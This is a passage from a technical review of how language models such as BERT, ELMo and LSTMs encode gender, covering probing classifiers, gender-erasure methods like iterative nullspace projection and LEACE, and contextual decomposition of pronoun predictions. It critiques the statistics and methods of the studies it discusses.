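In the sentence test, the subject hardly moved the job noun's vector along one direction in one layer, but the vector could still have contained information about the subject's gender. The classifier had learned that direction from words that are themselves male or female, like *koning* and *koningin* ("king" and "queen"). A model could store "this noun is female" and "this noun refers to a woman" in different directions, and the test would detect only the first.

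The choice of layer may matter too. Schröter and Basirat measured how much information about grammatical gender a simple classifier could extract from each layer of multilingual BERT, using nouns from seven languages. The amount generally rose through the network, peaked between layers 9 and 11 of 12, and fell slightly in the last layer. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) found the most gender information in the final layer of every model of this general type that it tested. Klein and colleagues looked only at the final layer and recommend comparing layers as a next step.

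Larger models use the stated gender, but not reliably. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Its texts introduce a technician with one pronoun, sometimes mention another person with a different one, and then leave a gap for the technician's pronoun. Copying parts of a model's internal state from one text to another revealed three influences on its choice: the pronoun already given for the technician, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype of the job. Together these accounted for at least 91% of each model's predictions. The stereotype competes with the context in these models but does not replace it, so the near-total lack of a subject effect in the Dutch model may be due to its small training set, the test, or both.

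### The ELMo classifier of 2019

In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues trained a nonlinear SVM to predict a person's gender from ELMo's vector for a job noun. They used English sentences in which the job noun and a gendered word refer to the same person, such as "the engineer went back to her home". The classifier correctly identified 95.1% of the male cases and 80.6% of the female ones.

This classifier learned from job nouns in context, whereas Klein and colleagues trained theirs on words like *vader* and then applied it to job nouns. That difference alone might explain why only one classifier detected the person's gender, although the models and languages also differ.

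Unequal class sizes cannot explain the gap between the genders in ELMo, because Zhao and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence, which made the numbers of female and male cases equal. But the evaluation set had only 62 sentences before swapping. The two percentages match 59 and 50 correct answers out of 62, a difference of nine sentences. If we treat the two groups as independent samples, the margin of error puts the gap anywhere from about 3 to 26 percentage points.

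Even a real gap in accuracy would not show how ELMo stores gender. If male and female cases again followed bell curves of equal width, moving the classifier's boundary would give about 90% accuracy for both genders without changing the vectors. The gap could also arise because ELMo's vectors vary more for female contexts, since its training text had far fewer female pronouns. Neither explanation requires ELMo to represent male as the absence of a female feature. The result is mainly of historical interest, as an early sign that accuracy can differ by gender even when the classes are balanced.

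### Probes that report results by gender

Most recent probing studies report one accuracy figure for both genders combined. For example, in *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) added instructions such as "Sign off as", followed by a common first name, to requests for emails and other workplace documents. A linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B distinguished male from female names with at most 71.7% accuracy. In a separate test with GPT-4, the gender of the name had almost no effect on how long, complex or formal the documents were.

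Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, report recall for each gender. They studied systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. When a speaker says "I was born", the French translation needs *né* for a man and *née* for a woman, and often only the voice indicates which is right. They trained probes on equal numbers of male and female examples to predict whether a speaker's pronoun is *he* or *she* from the system's internal representation of the speech.

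Recall was higher for women than for men in all of Fucci and colleagues' probes. The gap was largest for SeamlessM4T, in which an added component converts speech representations into a form that a text translation model can use. After this component, the probe recognised 90% of the women but only 24% of the men in the recordings for translation into Spanish. Fucci and colleagues attribute the skew to the probe's general difficulty in finding gender at that point. The same explanation may apply to the weak dimensions in the Dutch model.

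High recall in a weak classifier does not reliably identify a model's default gender. For SeamlessM4T, the classifier's recall was higher for female speakers, but the model's translations default to masculine forms. In Spanish, the model used the correct gender for 91% of the words that referred to male speakers and only 12% of those that referred to female speakers.

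## Experiments on training and on removing gender information

Researchers have studied how a model's vectors come to differ by gender by saving copies of the model during training or by changing its training text. They have tested whether the model's behaviour depends on that difference by deleting gender information from the vectors. A classifier applied to the finished model cannot show either of these things. Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) combined saved copies with deletion in *The Birth of Bias*, and Klein and colleagues later adapted their approach for Dutch.

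### A gender unit in an English LSTM

Van der Wal and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a running state after each word. They used about 90 million tokens of English Wikipedia, went through the text 40 times, and repeated the training from three random starting points. The vocabulary had 50,000 whole words, each with one fixed input vector. Current language models are transformers trained on far more text, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

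The researchers trained linear classifiers on the input vectors of 82 gendered word pairs such as *son* and *daughter*, keeping a fifth of the data for testing. A classifier using every dimension reached about 85% accuracy by the end of the first pass through the text and settled at about 93% after three. A classifier using a single dimension, which they call the gender unit, reached about 90% after four passes. A classifier using every dimension except the gender unit at first did as well as the full one, but it got worse during the first pass and fell behind the gender unit alone in the second, because training had concentrated most of the gender information in that unit.

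The test set had only about 33 words (a fifth of 164), so the gap between 90% and 93% is roughly one word per model. The pairs also included plurals and capitalised forms, so a plain random split could put *son* in the training set and *sons* in the test set, which would make the task easier.

Van der Wal and colleagues divide the training into three phases:

- **Formation** lasts for about the first 30% of the first pass. The dimension that best separates the genders keeps changing, and none of the early ones is the final gender unit.
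- **Consolidation** lasts until about the third pass. The gender unit stays the same, and the word vectors gradually rearrange themselves around it.
- **Specialisation** takes up the rest of the training, in which the differences that have already formed grow larger.

They then measured how far each word lay from the classifiers' boundaries. The gender unit mainly set female words apart, while the remaining dimensions mainly set male words apart. Van der Wal and colleagues interpret this result as a male default, in which the LSTM predicts a feminine word only after explicit evidence for one, and the gender unit carries that evidence.

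The result for the gender unit fits the marked-female account, because male words that only lack a female feature should cluster at one value, with the female words spread out beyond it. The result for the other dimensions fits less well, because nothing in them should set male words apart if male is only the absence of female. Together, the results look more like the two-feature account, with the female feature in one dimension and the male feature spread over many. But distances from a boundary depend on the intercept, and the classifiers learned only from male and female words.

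Job titles provide a partial third group. The researchers projected 54 of them onto a gender direction they had found using nine of the pairs. Among the eight strongly gendered jobs they plotted, those associated with women, such as *nurse* and *receptionist*, lay further from zero than those associated with men, such as *engineer* and *mechanic*. A marked female category would produce this pattern if zero were close to the male words. But the score omits the classifier's intercept, so the position of zero is uncertain here too, and the paper gives no position for words like *person*.

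### Iterative nullspace projection

To find out whether the LSTM's behaviour depended on this information, van der Wal and colleagues deleted it with a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. Iterative nullspace projection has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights define a direction.
2. Set every vector's projection on that direction to zero and leave the rest of the vector as it was.
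3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors. Nothing is left along the first direction, so the new one is at right angles to it.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common class.

The second step moves every vector into the classifier's "nullspace", the set of vectors whose projection on the classifier's weights is zero.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. They had grouped the words by position along the difference between *he* and *she*, so, as expected, a linear classifier could at first tell the two genders apart with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, because the method removes only what a linear classifier can use.

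They also compared ten rounds of the method with removing ten hand-picked directions, the differences between pairs like *woman* and *man*. A linear classifier's accuracy fell to 54.4% after the learned directions were removed, but only to 80.7% after the hand-picked ones were. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions, and Klein and colleagues cite this to support their finding that gender is widely distributed in the Dutch model.

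### Why many rounds do not prove many features

The method can need several rounds even when gender is a single feature. For example, if vectors have two numbers, and male words average (1, 0) while female words average (−1, 0), only the first number differs by gender. A classifier may still give some weight to the second number, for instance because it helps to cancel out noise in the first. If the classifier's direction is (0.8, 0.6), deleting it leaves only the direction at right angles to it, (0.6, −0.8). Male words average 0.6 on this remaining direction and female words average −0.6, so 60 per cent of the original gap remains and a second classifier will detect it. With hundreds of dimensions, each new classifier can miss part of the gap in a different way.

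Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, give a geometric reason for this. A support vector machine finds the widest gap between two groups, so the words at the edges of the groups determine the direction it finds, and the many words in the interior have little or no influence. They proposed instead deleting the direction that runs from one group's average to the other's. On the same kind of GloVe data, one such deletion reduced linear accuracy to 50.6%, while the iterative method needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. The single deletion also did less damage. It changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), compared with 43 for the iterative method.

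After 35 rounds, the similarities between word vectors matched human judgments better, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. This improvement came mostly from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed their single deletion with 34 deletions of random directions, the correlation still reached an average of 0.478.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) starts from the result that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing if, and only if, the groups have the same average vector. With two groups, changing the vectors along a single direction is always enough to make the averages equal, at least on the data used to calculate them. *LEACE* (2023) makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. On BERT's vectors for short biographies, it reduced the accuracy of gender classifiers to chance with a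 small change, which the iterative method did not achieve. *MANCE* (2026) explains that a nonlinear classifier may still succeed afterwards, for example because one group varies more than the other along some direction.

The same result means that hiding gender by deleting one direction is not evidence for a single gender feature. On the two-feature account, male words average c + m and female words average c + f. These averages differ by m − f, so deleting that direction makes them equal. The number of directions needed to hide a two-way distinction therefore does not help choose between the three accounts.

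Comparing neutral words for people with male and female words would make the number of deleted directions informative. If male and female are opposite poles, or female is a marked category, the averages of the three groups lie on one line, and deleting one direction makes them equal. If male and female are two separate features, the averages form a triangle, and making them equal takes two deletions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues ran a version with neutral words and deleted two directions. But their neutral words, like those of Ravfogel and colleagues, were chosen at random from vocabulary with little similarity to the difference between *he* and *she*. Such words differ from words for people in many other ways, and choosing them for low similarity keeps them away from both ends of the gender direction.

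### What deletion did to the LSTM

Van der Wal and colleagues applied up to ten rounds of the iterative method to the LSTM's input vectors, once with the model after the first pass and once after the fortieth. They measured the effect on where job titles fell along the gender direction in the input vectors, and on a downstream task, which depends on the output of the whole network. The task used 276 sentence templates such as "A janitor is playing the guitar", each with versions about a man and a woman. A job counted as male-biased if the LSTM's final state for the job sentence was more similar to its state for the sentence about a man.

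In the fully trained model, the two measures correlated at about 0.6 across job titles. Deleting gender from the input vectors reduced the average downstream bias from around 0.3 to just above 0.01, so the network's behaviour depended on that information. Three rounds of deletion worked best, as the LSTM's ability to predict text barely declined up to that point but got worse from the fourth round on. Deletion was less effective on the model after its first pass through the training data, when gender was not yet as concentrated in one dimension.

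The effects on male and female bias differed. In the input vectors, one round greatly reduced the bias of the four jobs associated with women but increased that of the four associated with men. We would expect the reduction for the women's jobs if the first direction was close to the gender unit, which mainly sets female words apart. In the downstream task, however, the first round affected male bias more, and it took more than two rounds to reduce both. Van der Wal and colleagues write that they have "no satisfying explanation" for this.

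After the first round, every word has a projection of exactly zero on the deleted direction, so the later increase in male bias must come from a newly fitted one. The job *engineer* scored as more male because it lies further out on this next-best direction than it did on the original. This fits the finding that the other dimensions mainly set male words apart.

The downstream result may partly reflect how the task compares sentences. If *man* and *engineer* are at 0 on a gender axis and *woman* is at −2, as on the marked-female account, *engineer* is closer to *man*, which counts as male bias. Deleting the axis moves *woman* to 0, and the male bias disappears even though *engineer* has not moved. A female feature can therefore produce male bias in this task. But the same deletion should also remove the female bias of *nurse*, unless *nurse* and *woman* share other associations that the first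 round of deletion leaves in place. The explanation is therefore at best partial, and it could be tested by deleting gender from the job titles but not from *man* and *woman*.

The experiment also did not test for a male default. It used eight jobs, chosen for their strong bias on both measures, and compared similarities between sentences. To distinguish between the accounts, it would have needed to check whether *he* became more likely after a word like *mother* once the female signal was removed.

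### What the Dutch study repeated

Klein and colleagues found nearly the same final accuracy in their Dutch BERT model, but no single gender unit. Accuracy levelled off after about 20 passes through the training text instead of three, partly because the Dutch corpus is smaller. Three passes through the English text cover about 270 million words, and 20 passes through the Dutch training books cover a little over 400 million.

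The two studies also looked at different parts of their models. Van der Wal and colleagues classified fixed input vectors, one per word, while the Dutch study used vectors from the last layer, which vary with the sentence. The type of network may also matter. An LSTM scales each number in its running state separately, and this LSTM used the same table of word vectors for input and output, which ties the dimensions of the word vectors to those of the state. There is less reason to expect a transformer to keep a property in one dimension. The studies differ in so many ways that the missing gender unit cannot be attributed to any one difference.

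Klein and colleagues say their finding that male is diffuse and female concentrated is similar to the earlier one. However, their finding relies on recall, which has problems when the classes are unequal, instead of distances from a boundary. They did not repeat the deletion experiment, so there is no Dutch result to compare with the odd order in which male and female bias fell.

### Frequency as a cause

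One explanation for a male default is that texts mention men more often than women. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for traces of this in their Wikipedia text. They measured how much more often than chance each job title occurred near female words such as *she* and near male words such as *he*, then compared the results with the share of women in each job in US labour statistics. The correlations had strengths of 0.23 for female words, 0.12 for male words and 0.33 for the difference between the two. They took this to suggest that writers use male words in a more general sense, so a nearby *he* is less informative about a job than a nearby *she*. With only 54 jobs, though, correlations below about 0.27 could be due to chance.

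The LSTM's associations changed during training. In the formation phase, the only good predictor of a job title's bias was how often the title occurred. By the end of consolidation, the bias had a correlation of about 0.4 with the labour statistics, which the model had never seen. Some pattern in the text must have carried this information, but the researchers could not identify it.

Correlations like these don't show what would happen if the frequencies were different. Conti and Wisniewski (2023) varied the frequencies directly in *Using Artificial French Data to Understand the Emergence of Gender Bias*. They wrote a grammar for a simplified French, in which each rule has a probability, and used it to generate 10,000 training sentences at a time. The sentences are grammatical but have no sensible meaning, so the nouns carry no stereotypes. Some phrases show a noun's gender, as in *une artiste*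 ("an artist", feminine), and others don't, as in *chaque artiste* ("each artist").

They trained 20 small three-layer transformers for each condition, then trained a probe on each model's final layer to predict the gender of nouns. They tested the probe on nouns that were not in its training data. The first experiment separated what a model had stored about a noun from what it could infer from the phrase.

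| Phrases with this noun in the model's training text | Accuracy when the test phrase hides gender | Accuracy when the test phrase shows gender |
|---|---|---|
| Always hide gender | 50.4% | 95.8% |
| Always show gender | 99.3% | 100.0% |

The models stored a noun's gender when the training text indicated it, and could also infer it from the phrase for nouns whose gender they had never seen. When neither the training text nor the phrase indicated the gender, the probe performed at chance.

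The second experiment added nouns that can be either gender, like *artiste*. Some of them were feminine in 75% of the training phrases that showed gender. When the test phrase hid gender, the probe classified these nouns as feminine 60.9% of the time. The models leaned towards the more common gender but did not exaggerate the imbalance. When the test phrase showed gender, the probe followed it almost perfectly, even when the noun had more often been the other gender in training. In phrases that hid gender, accuracy rose only slightly with a noun's overall frequency, from 73.9% for the rarest quarter of nouns to 77.3% for the most common.

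Conti and Wisniewski's last experiment tested whether frequency alone produces a masculine default. They varied the share of feminine noun phrases in the training text in five steps from 50% to 10%, then tested nouns that had appeared only in phrases that hide gender. If frequency were enough, the probe should have called more of these nouns masculine as feminine phrases became rarer, but the imbalance had no substantial effect. Individual models leaned strongly masculine or feminine at every level, even when the training text was balanced.

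This is good evidence that a large majority of masculine phrases does not automatically make masculine the default for unknown nouns. It is weaker evidence about language models in general. The probe may cause some of the variation between models. In the two grammars that the paper prints, the probe was trained only on phrases that show gender, so phrases that hide gender could all fall on one side of its boundary for reasons unrelated to a default. The researchers did not test which article or pronoun the models themselves would predict.

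The artificial language is also more symmetrical than French, because its rules for masculine and feminine phrases mirror each other and no rule makes a masculine noun refer to a mixed group or to a person of unknown gender. The experiment therefore removed markedness and varied only frequency. If models trained on natural language learn a default from generic masculine forms, models trained on this language could not have learned it that way.

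Two studies of models trained on real data also suggest that frequency is only part of the explanation. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate speech and compared their choices with the training data term by term. When one system chose a masculine form in Spanish, that form was usually the more common one for that term in the training data (221 of 243 cases). But none of the systems closely matched the balance of masculine and feminine forms for each term. The study concludes that the overall surplus of masculine forms influences the systems, though not through simple memorisation.

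*Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares models that fill in a hidden word, like BERT, with models that predict the next word. Both kinds were trained on the same text, so word frequency cannot explain differences between them. The fill-in models chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often. Both kinds had a strong male bias, which was slightly stronger in the next-word models. In those models, the share of male pronouns declined as the models got larger. The researchers had to test the fill-in models by having them fill a gap and the next-word models by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which may account for some of the contrast. Outside gender, word frequency also does not explain why a similar LSTM defaults to the singular.

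### Balanced and gender-swapped training text

Changing the pronouns in real training text changes what a model learns. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) repeated a short stretch of the training of OLMo 2 with altered documents, starting from partly trained copies with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The test sentences mention two people by occupation and then use a pronoun, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to say whom the pronoun refers to. The researchers selected cases in which the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it did not.

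Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the stereotypical pronouns with those of the other gender in every document that mentioned one of these occupations. After retraining, the gap in accuracy between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences was smaller at both model sizes, for jobs associated with men and for jobs associated with women. Pronouns in the same document as a job title are therefore one cause of that job's stereotype, though Nadkarni and colleagues stress that these pronouns are not the only one. The experiment did not include a condition with evenly balanced pronouns, where a general male default would show up.

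Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, balanced male and female terms across an entire training text, a collection of about 100 million words that includes speech to children, books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Male terms made up 2.07% of the collection and female terms 1.03%. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the text about 59% longer. They used small models similar to BERT. As a control, they trained another model on the original text plus repeats of the same number of randomly chosen sentences.

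In the original training, the model's bias rose early and then levelled off. Balancing the text clearly limited this rise, with similar results from four random starting points. Repeating random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so most of the effect came from the balance itself. But the bias scores count how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype, so a model could score well and still write *he* for every person of unknown gender.

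Even a direct test for a male default in a model trained on such balanced text would not identify the default's cause. Reversing every gendered sentence turns "a student must bring his book" into "a student must bring her book", so the balanced text uses the feminine generically as often as the masculine. This removes the differences in both frequency and markedness between the genders, so if the default disappeared, either change could be responsible.

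Training models on two other texts would separate the effect of frequency from that of generic use. One text would add sentences about particular women until *she* was as common as *he*, but leave the generic masculines alone. A default that comes from frequency should then disappear, while one that comes from generic use should remain. The other text would replace only the generic masculines, for example with *they*, and leave particular men in the majority, which should have the opposite effect. Using models the size of Trhlik and colleagues' would make this practical, since they train in about 30 hours of graphics processor time, compared with over 500 for the standard BERT.

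## Splitting a pronoun prediction into evidence and default

A neural network adds constants to its calculations regardless of input, and a male default could be in those constants rather than in the word vectors. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, measured how much of a pronoun prediction came from the words of the sentence and how much from the constants. This was the first direct report of a male default inside a language model. They studied an English LSTM from 2018, trained on Wikipedia, which is tiny by current standards, with two layers of 650 units each.

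### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) devised the method, contextual decomposition, in *Beyond Word Importance* to explain how LSTMs judge whether a review is positive or negative. In "used to be my favorite", it identified "my favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, while older methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative.

An LSTM's running state is a vector, h. For a chosen phrase such as *the nun*, contextual decomposition writes the state as

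h = β + γ

where β is the part due to the phrase and γ is the remainder. The last layer multiplies the state by a matrix D and adds an output intercept b for each word in the vocabulary, so the scores are Dβ + Dγ + b. The score for *she* therefore has a part from *the nun*, a part from everything else and a fixed part.

Researchers have to follow the split through every update of the state to know β at the end of a sentence. This is difficult partly because the network passes sums through curved functions such as tanh, which squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. Suppose a phrase and a constant each contribute 1 to such a sum. The tanh of 1 is 0.76 and the tanh of 2 is 0.96, so whichever contribution is counted first gets 0.76 and the second adds only 0.20. Averaging over both orders gives each 0.48.

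Multiplication is the other difficulty. An LSTM multiplies new information by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it enters the state. The information and the gate each have parts that come from the phrase, from other words and from constants, so some of the resulting products have a mixed origin. Each update yields 15 products, and researchers have to decide which belong to β. Murdoch and colleagues left out every product that involved other words. Jumelet and colleagues also included those in which the information came from the phrase and other words contributed only to the gate.

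To isolate the constants, the same method can assign every word to γ, so that β contains only what comes from the constants and the network's starting state. This part still depends somewhat on text, because the words of the sentence control the gates and the network reaches its starting state by reading a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker.

### The pronoun experiment

The test sentences had the form "The monk liked the nun, because", and the next word was *he* or *she*. One set used words with lexical gender, such as *king*, *bride* and *father*. The other used job titles with only stereotypical gender, such as *doctor* and *nurse*. Each set had 500 sentences for each of the four combinations of subject and object gender.

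The table shows the percentage of sentences in which *he* scored higher than *she*. The figures in brackets leave out the output intercepts.

| Subject, object | Whole model | Subject only | Object only | Constants only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, man | 100 | 100 (93.2) | 100 (97.8) | 100 (93.2) |
| Man, woman | 58.6 | 100 (86.4) | 47.2 (0.8) | 100 (96.0) |
| Woman, man | 37.0 | 29.2 (0.6) | 100 (97.2) | 100 (98.0) |
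| Woman, woman | 1.2 | 77.2 (0.8) | 88.8 (1.2) | 100 (92.2) |
| Male job, male job | 100 | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (88.0) |
| Male job, female job | 94.6 | 100 (99.6) | 95.4 (84.0) | 100 (84.8) |
| Female job, male job | 88.8 | 90.6 (77.4) | 100 (100) | 100 (91.0) |
| Female job, female job | 84.6 | 92.8 (75.6) | 97.4 (84.0) | 100 (89.2) |

The whole model nearly always chose the right pronoun when both people had the same lexical gender. When one was a man and the other a woman, it tended to favour the pronoun that matched the subject. On average across the two mixed conditions, *he* scored higher in 48% of sentences, so the model did not favour men overall. Since the constants favoured *he* throughout, the female nouns must have had a larger effect than the male ones. This resembles the larger female component in the word vectors that Bailey et al. and Zhou et al. studied.

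The result was very different for job titles, where *he* scored higher in 84.6% of the sentences in which both jobs were stereotypically female. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model treats stereotypically male jobs as male but not stereotypically female jobs as female.

These percentages record only which pronoun scored higher, so they would miss a stereotype that lowered the probability of *he* from 90% to 60%. Jumelet and colleagues also used a graded measure, and female jobs again did not favour *she*. This measure divides a phrase's contribution to each pronoun by that pronoun's total score, which can distort the comparison. For example, a phrase that adds 2 to both scores leaves the odds unchanged. But if the totals are 10 for *he* and 8 for *she*, the phrase provides 20% of the score for *he* and 25% of the score for *she*, so it seems to favour *she*. This distortion could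 exaggerate the effect of female nouns, but it would not explain why female jobs leaned male.

### The output intercepts for *he* and *she*

The output intercept was 7.75 for *he* and 6.09 for *she*, a difference of 1.66 on the logarithmic scale. If nothing else distinguished the two pronouns, *he* would be about 5.3 times (e^1.66) as likely as *she* and get 84% of their combined probability. In the training text, *he* was nearly four times as frequent, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 and a share of 80%.

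Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, explain why the two ratios might be similar. Before normalisation, the probability of a word is a product of two factors:

e^(score from context) × e^(output intercept)

The second factor is the same in every sentence. With no information from the context, the best prediction is each word's overall frequency, so the intercept should be close to the logarithm of that frequency. According to *Grounded Compositional Outputs for Adaptive Language Modeling* (2020), the intercepts of conventional language models roughly capture this. But in the translation models that Meister and colleagues trained, the output intercepts hardly moved from their starting values, so those models must have stored word frequency elsewhere.

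The 1.66 could therefore reflect only how common the word *he* is, not anything about the category male. It is also large compared with the effect of a single female noun. In sentences about two women, the subject's contribution favoured *she* 99.2% of the time without the output intercepts but only 22.8% with them. The female subject's effect was therefore usually smaller than 1.66, and the model needed the rest of the sentence to predict *she*.

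### The constants inside the network

The constants that remained after setting aside the output intercepts favoured *he* in 92–98% of the sentences with lexical gender and 85–91% of those with job titles, so the intercepts don't account for the whole default. The rest is already in the network's state before the readout, which makes it better evidence than the intercepts for a default in the representation.

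It might still be an effect of word frequency. If the constants push the state in a direction that makes all common words more likely, *he* gains more than *she* because it is more common. Scores for *husband* and *wife* could rule this out, but Jumelet and colleagues compared only the two pronouns. They also don't report the whole model's predictions without the output intercepts, which would show how much of the 84.6% depends on them.

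A more basic problem is that the division between words and constants depends on an arbitrary zero point, as it does in a probe. Adding the same vector to every word's input vector and adjusting the constants to compensate would leave every prediction unchanged, but could make a marked female category look like one of two opposite poles. The constants that Jumelet and colleagues isolated therefore depend on where training happened to leave the word vectors. If those vectors average to about zero, the constants show how the network responds to an average word, and most words have nothing to do with people. A sentence about two people of unspecified gender would be a better baseline, but the only such sentences in the experiment used job titles chosen for their stereotypes.

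### Singular as the default number

Jumelet and colleagues used the same method to study subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The boys near the car greet". They took the sentences from *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), which had studied the same LSTM. With only the constants, the singular verb scored higher in 93–100% of sentences with a phrase between subject and verb, whether the subject was singular or plural.

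Here the default is singular, although the plural verbs in the test were over five times as frequent in the training text as the singular ones. The output intercepts reflected this frequency and on average favoured the plural, but the constants inside the network favoured the singular strongly enough to outweigh them. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that a default does not follow directly from frequency. The experiment with artificial French supports this, because a surplus of masculine phrases produced no consistent masculine default.

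However, the total count of a verb form may be the wrong frequency to compare. Lakretz and colleagues point out that the English plural form is identical to the infinitive and several other forms, so *greet* also occurs in "to greet" and "I greet", which have no plural subject. Singular verbs might well be more common after a noun subject, and the constants could reflect this because the sentence controls the gates. Jumelet and colleagues give no counts for verbs in that position. The problem is smaller for *he* and *she*, which occur in the same grammatical positions.

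The experiments on grammatical number also show that a default can coexist with an explicit signal for the same category. Lakretz and colleagues set each of the LSTM's 1,300 units to zero in turn and found one that mattered for singular subjects and another that mattered for plural ones. Without the singular unit, accuracy fell from 87% to 54% when a plural noun stood between a singular subject and its verb. Without the plural unit, it fell from 92% to 48% in the reverse case. The model therefore represented singular explicitly, not only as the absence of plural. The default was enough for most simple sentences, but the singular signal was needed when a plural noun came between the subject and verb. A network could likewise have a male default in its constants and a separate male feature elsewhere.

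Newer models provide some evidence that plural is a marked category. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for grammatical number in the input vectors of Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. Nearly all the features it found indicated plural, and the only singular feature was in Llama. In Pythia and Gemma, removing a plural feature to make a prompt singular usually had a stronger effect than making a singular prompt plural, but not in Llama.

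### How much depends on the bookkeeping

When one of the contributions was a constant, Murdoch and colleagues always counted it first instead of averaging over all orders, because this improved their results. In the tanh example, this gives the constant 0.76 and the phrase 0.20, instead of 0.48 each. Jumelet and colleagues noticed the consequences only after reviewers had read their paper. They then switched to averaging over all orders and put the earlier results in an appendix.

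| Measurement | All orders | Constants first |
|---|---|---|
| *He* scores higher, constants only | 100% | 100% |
| *He* scores higher, subject only, two women | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| *He* scores higher, subject only, woman then man | 29.2% | 6.2% |
| Singular verb scores higher, singular subject without constants | 60.5–76.2% | 7.7–14.8% |
| Plural verb scores higher, plural subject without constants | 99.8–100% | 65.7–82.7% |

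The male and singular defaults appear with both methods, but the methods disagree in the fourth row, which tests whether a singular noun has a signal of its own. This test distinguishes a marked plural from two separate features, one for each number. Singular subjects favour singular verbs even without the constants if all orders count, but not if the constants come first. The contribution of the unmarked noun therefore depends partly on which method is used. Jumelet and colleagues do not report the corresponding test for gender, which would check whether a male noun favours *he* without help from the constants.

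Later work found related weaknesses. *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020) reports that the parts add up to the original scores almost exactly, with an average error below 0.001%. But the division of credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words is still approximate, and changing the other words can change the phrase's part. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) traces this to the equations themselves. The contribution of *the nun* may therefore differ between two sentences just because the other words differ.

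*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) tested other methods for measuring interactions on small networks that had learned artificial languages with known rules. The methods varied widely in how well they recovered the rules, and success on these networks did not reliably predict success on a large language model. The 2019 pronoun result was checked on only one other network, a second English language model from 2016, which gave similar results.

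### Defaults in transformers

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to transformers. The adapted method found the attention components behind three standard tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name, in seconds rather than hours. None of the tasks involved gender. This version divides each constant between β and γ in proportion to their sizes. If the phrase contributes 3, the remainder contributes 1 and the constant is 2, the phrase gets 4.5 and the remainder 1.5. Because the constant no longer has its own share, repeating the pronoun experiment would require a different rule.

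In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found a constant vector just before the output of BERT and GPT-2 that makes common words more likely. In the smaller of two BERT models, the states before this point were almost at right angles to the vector, so the frequency effect came from the readout. Removing the vector moved the average predictions of the smallest GPT-2 model far from the word frequencies in its training text, but had little effect on the largest.

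Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a similar direction in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, in models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. Here the influence of frequency varies with the text. The probability of a word is approximately proportional to

(frequency of the word)^λ × (support from context)

where λ measures how much the model relies on frequency. It is high at the start of a text and falls as the context becomes more informative, and larger models generally have lower values.

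If *he* is four times as frequent as *she* and the context supports both equally, λ = 1 would give *he* odds of 4 to 1, λ = 0.5 would give odds of 2 to 1, and λ = 0 would give even odds. A male default that comes only from word frequency should therefore weaken in larger models and longer texts. Liu and colleagues showed that changing λ while a model runs changes its predictions, though they did not study pronouns. Setting λ to zero after a phrase such as "the plumber said that" would show how much of a preference for *he* remains without the frequency term.

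## Circuits and steering in transformer language models

Researchers have used three newer tools to look for representations of gender in transformers. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that can reproduce its behaviour on one task. An attribution graph maps how much each internal feature raises or lowers other features and the output word in a single prediction. Steering means changing the strength of features or directions while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. The models in these experiments date from 2019 to 2025 and have between 124 million and 72 billion parameters, so most are much larger than the LSTMs but well behind current systems.

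### Weakening gender features in Gemma-2-2B

An informal experiment by the pseudonymous author eggsyntax comes close to the removal test. In *Micro-experiment*, eggsyntax drew attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small model Google released in 2024, on the prompts *John was a young* and *Mary was a young*. The most likely next nouns included *man*, *boy* and *lad* for John and *woman*, *girl* and *lady* for Mary.

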